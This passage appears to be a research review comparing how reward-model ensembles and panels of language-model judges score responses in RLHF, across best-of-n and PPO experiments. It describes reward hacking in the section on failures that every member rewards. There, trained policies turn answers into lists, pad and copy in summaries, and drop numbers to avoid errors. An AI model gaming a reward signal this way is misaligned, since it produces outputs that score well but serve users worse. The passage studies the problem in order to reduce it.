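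There are two reasons to be cautious about the mean's lead. First, the optimization pressure was light (at most about 3.2 nats for best-of-64, against 8.4 in the synthetic experiments), so conservative rules had little overoptimization to prevent. Second, the results for individual rules all come from T5-XXL. The average of five reward models is probably the best available predictor of how another model trained on the same labels will score a response, so evaluating with T5-XXL may overstate the mean's advantage.

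### PPO, rule by rule

Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength β of the KL penalty (the paper's λ). Their PPO tables leave out the minimum, so they compare only three rules. This is the highest T5-XXL reward that each reached at any β, with pretraining seeds:

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Mean | Median | Lower confidence bound, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
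| Dialogue, 3B | 2.32 | 2.65 | 2.61 | 2.69 |
| Dialogue, 770M | 1.83 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 2.29 |
| Dialogue, 220M | 1.43 | 1.75 | 1.66 | 1.70 |
| Summaries, 3B | 1.73 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| Summaries, 770M | 1.51 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| Summaries, 220M | −0.40 | −0.34 | −0.32 | −0.25 |

I can't find a clear best among the three rules in this table. Averaged over the six rows, they are within 0.02 of each other and about 0.4 above the single model. With fine-tuning seeds, the mean peaked higher than the lower confidence bound at 770M and 3B, but lower at 220M on both tasks. The 220M result fits the best-of-n exception for small models.

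For the 3B ensembles, the highest reward came at the weakest penalty tried, so the true peak may lie beyond the tested range. The 220M models did go past their peak. On dialogue, halving β from 0.05 to 0.025 had these effects:

| Reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, lower confidence bound | 1.59 | 0.24 |
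| Pretraining seeds, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining seeds, lower confidence bound | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Subtracting a standard deviation helped slightly with fine-tuning seeds. With pretraining seeds, the reward fell twice as far under this conservative rule as under the mean, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that penalizing disagreement prevents overoptimization. The table gives no error bars, and the final reward can vary widely once a policy is on the steep side of its peak, so this one reversal isn't strong evidence against the penalty, though it doesn't support it either.

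PaLM 2's ratings showed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's did. By PaLM 2's ratings, policies that moved further from their starting point won less often, even with 3B reward models. These ratings also confirmed that ensembles beat single models under both best-of-n and PPO. With best-of-n, pretraining ensembles were rated significantly better on summaries, but the kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue.

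### Failures that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for ways in which the trained policies had drifted from both the initial policy and the human data. They tracked these through PPO, for pretraining ensembles of 770M models under the mean rule and for each member used alone:

- On dialogue, about 8% of the answers in the preference data are lists, whether people preferred or rejected them. After PPO about half of the policy's answers were lists.
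- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
- The factual summaries became shorter and dropped their numbers. A summary that gives no figures can't get one wrong.

The third failure also explains why ensembles helped little on the factual task and why varying the pretraining seed made little difference there. Every reward model led its policy to the same low-effort strategy.

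The length and copying failures start from slight preferences in the human data, which all five members extend too far in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but are overconfident far from the training data. As the theory implies, penalizing disagreement cannot correct errors that all members share.

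The evidence that no scoring rule can prevent these failures is weaker for lists than for length, copying and missing numbers. The share of lists rose to about half for the ensemble and for three of its five members, but the policies trained on the other two members used lists less. If those two members scored lists lower, taking the minimum might have prevented the drift, but nobody plotted the minimum or the lower confidence bound for this failure.

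### Why the results differ from the synthetic ones

Both studies found that most of the gain comes from using an ensemble at all, and that the scoring rules differ little in best-of-n. Their PPO results differ. Coste and colleagues found that the minimum and the variance penalty beat the mean by 4 to 5 points on average, and that neither overoptimized with a weak KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a conservative rule, and their ensembles still overoptimized.

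Ensemble diversity can't be why Coste and colleagues got better results, because they varied only the fine-tuning seed, which produces the weaker kind of ensemble.

The evaluator also probably doesn't explain the remaining overoptimization. T5-XXL was trained on the same labels as the reward models, so it should miss some of their errors and make the ensembles look safer than they are. Reward hacking still appeared under T5-XXL's scores, and more appeared under the independent evaluator's.

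The source of the labels is a more likely explanation, since conservative scoring rules can do little about preferences that annotators share. In the synthetic setup, any preference the gold model has for length counts as quality in both the labels and the final score, so an ensemble that learns it does not score worse.

Model size could account for part of the gap. The smallest synthetic proxies had 7 million parameters, far fewer than the smallest T5, and conservative rules did best on human data when the reward models were small. But conservative rules also beat the mean by 7 points in the synthetic PPO runs with 1.3B proxies, which were trained on flipped labels. Small models and flipped labels both make ensemble members noisier, so conservative rules may help only when the members are noisy.

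The two studies also ran PPO for different lengths of time. Coste and colleagues recorded reward and KL distance during a run, usually of 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for a fixed 20,000 steps at each β, roughly to convergence, and used the last checkpoint. They object that a policy taken partway through a run may not yet have the highest reward available at its KL distance. A short run may also end before overoptimization appears. The 10,000-step synthetic run stayed stable, which is evidence against this, although steps with different batch sizes and learning rates aren't equivalent.

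The penalties also differ. Coste and colleagues subtracted 0.5 times the variance in their main best-of-n comparison, after trying several weights. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted one standard deviation and didn't tune it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached several scoring heads to one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained them all on the same preference data, and found variances between 3 and 14, with a mean above 4. Some of that spread may come from each head's arbitrary zero point. The two penalties are equal at a variance of 4, but for the most disputed responses, at a variance of 14, the variance penalty would subtract 7 points and the standard deviation penalty 3.7.

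No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, come closest. They broadly follow the PPO pipeline of Coste and colleagues, with 3,000 steps and a KL penalty of 0.01, but train their reward models on the human preferences in AlpacaFarm. Their own method trains one reward model with several specialized parts and then merges the parts into an ordinary network. They compared policies trained with it against policies trained with four-member ensembles, using GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. These are the method's wins minus losses, in percentage points, for two versions of it:

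| Opponent | Version with 4 active parts | Version with 6 active parts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −5.3 | 4.4 |
| Mean minus variance | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| Minimum | 17.4 | 16.8 |

Both versions did worst against the mean and best against the minimum, the reverse of the synthetic PPO ranking. The reversal appeared without training to convergence or replacing variance with standard deviation. This suggests that the human labels caused it, though the model family, ensemble size and judge also changed. The comparison is also indirect, because Fu and Xue never matched the ensemble policies against each other. The judge declared a tie on 60% to 74% of prompts.

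A cleaner test is possible because Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 pretrained T5 models. A researcher could have T5-XXL relabel the human comparisons, train new reward models on those labels, and repeat the PPO runs with everything else unchanged. If the conservative rules then outperformed the mean, the change in labels would explain it.

Two other recent papers provide little evidence for choosing between the scoring rules. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with the variance-penalized ensemble on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm. The method uses one reward model and gives less weight to a response if a small change in that model would reverse the direction of the policy's update. It had the highest win rate in most settings, but the main comparison doesn't list a mean-rule ensemble,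 so it doesn't help choose between rules. In the math test by Afrin and Shihab, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty each selected one more correct answer than the mean, and the interval for that difference runs from −1.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Those two rules also overstated the quality of the selected answers more than the mean did.

### Panels of language-model judges

Many developers now have a general language model score each response against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. Several such judges form an ensemble, but its members are not interchangeable because some judges are better than others.

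In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, using each of five judges separately. Scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the judge. Training on the average of the ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.307, which was above the 0.296 from Gemini alone but well below the 0.338 from DeepSeek alone.

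They did better by ignoring responses on which the judges disagreed. Their training algorithm samples eight responses per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the two ratings of a response differ by more than a threshold, it receives the average reward of the remaining responses, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages it. Suppose the judges rate a response 5 and 1, and the remaining responses average 3.5. The mean gives it 3, which makes the response slightly less likely, and the minimum gives it 1, which makes it much less likely. The filter gives it 3.5, which has no effect on the response and avoids treating the low rating as correct.

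With this filter, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair rose from 0.307 to 0.347. A pair of DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted toward whichever judge was more confident in its rating, had the best result, 0.364. A judge from another model family also ranked the policy from this pair first. On a science benchmark, the same method's lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

The threshold results make me doubt the size of the gain. On a 1,000-prompt subset, the score was 0.314 with no filter, 0.330 with 5% of responses dropped, and 0.251 with 14% dropped. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that a filter can be too strict. But with only 2% dropped, the score was 0.273, well below the score with no filter. It is hard to see how dropping one response in fifty could do that. Much of the variation probably comes from differences between training runs, which the reported intervals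 don't include.

Liu and colleagues didn't test the minimum or a variance penalty, but we can infer from their logs how the minimum would probably behave. In further runs that paired GPT-4o mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the responses that the filter dropped. On disputed responses, the minimum would therefore almost always be DeepSeek's rating, and worst-case scoring would amount to trusting the stricter judge. That might be right, since in one example GPT-4o mini gave 4.99 to an answer that contradicted an essential item in the rubric, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. The filter discards such disagreements, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it could exclude cases where only one judge notices a safety problem.

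*EvoLM* (2026), which trains language models together with the rubrics that score them, compared five ways of combining five small judges, including averaging, majority voting and a reward that penalizes disagreement. The disagreement penalty gave the best final policy of these, at 67.7%, but training with a single judge gave 69.3%. That single judge, Qwen3-1.7B, also did the evaluation, which probably favours the policy trained with it alone over those that had to satisfy four other judges as well. The five combination rules, which all share that disadvantage, ranged only from 66.2% to 67.7%.
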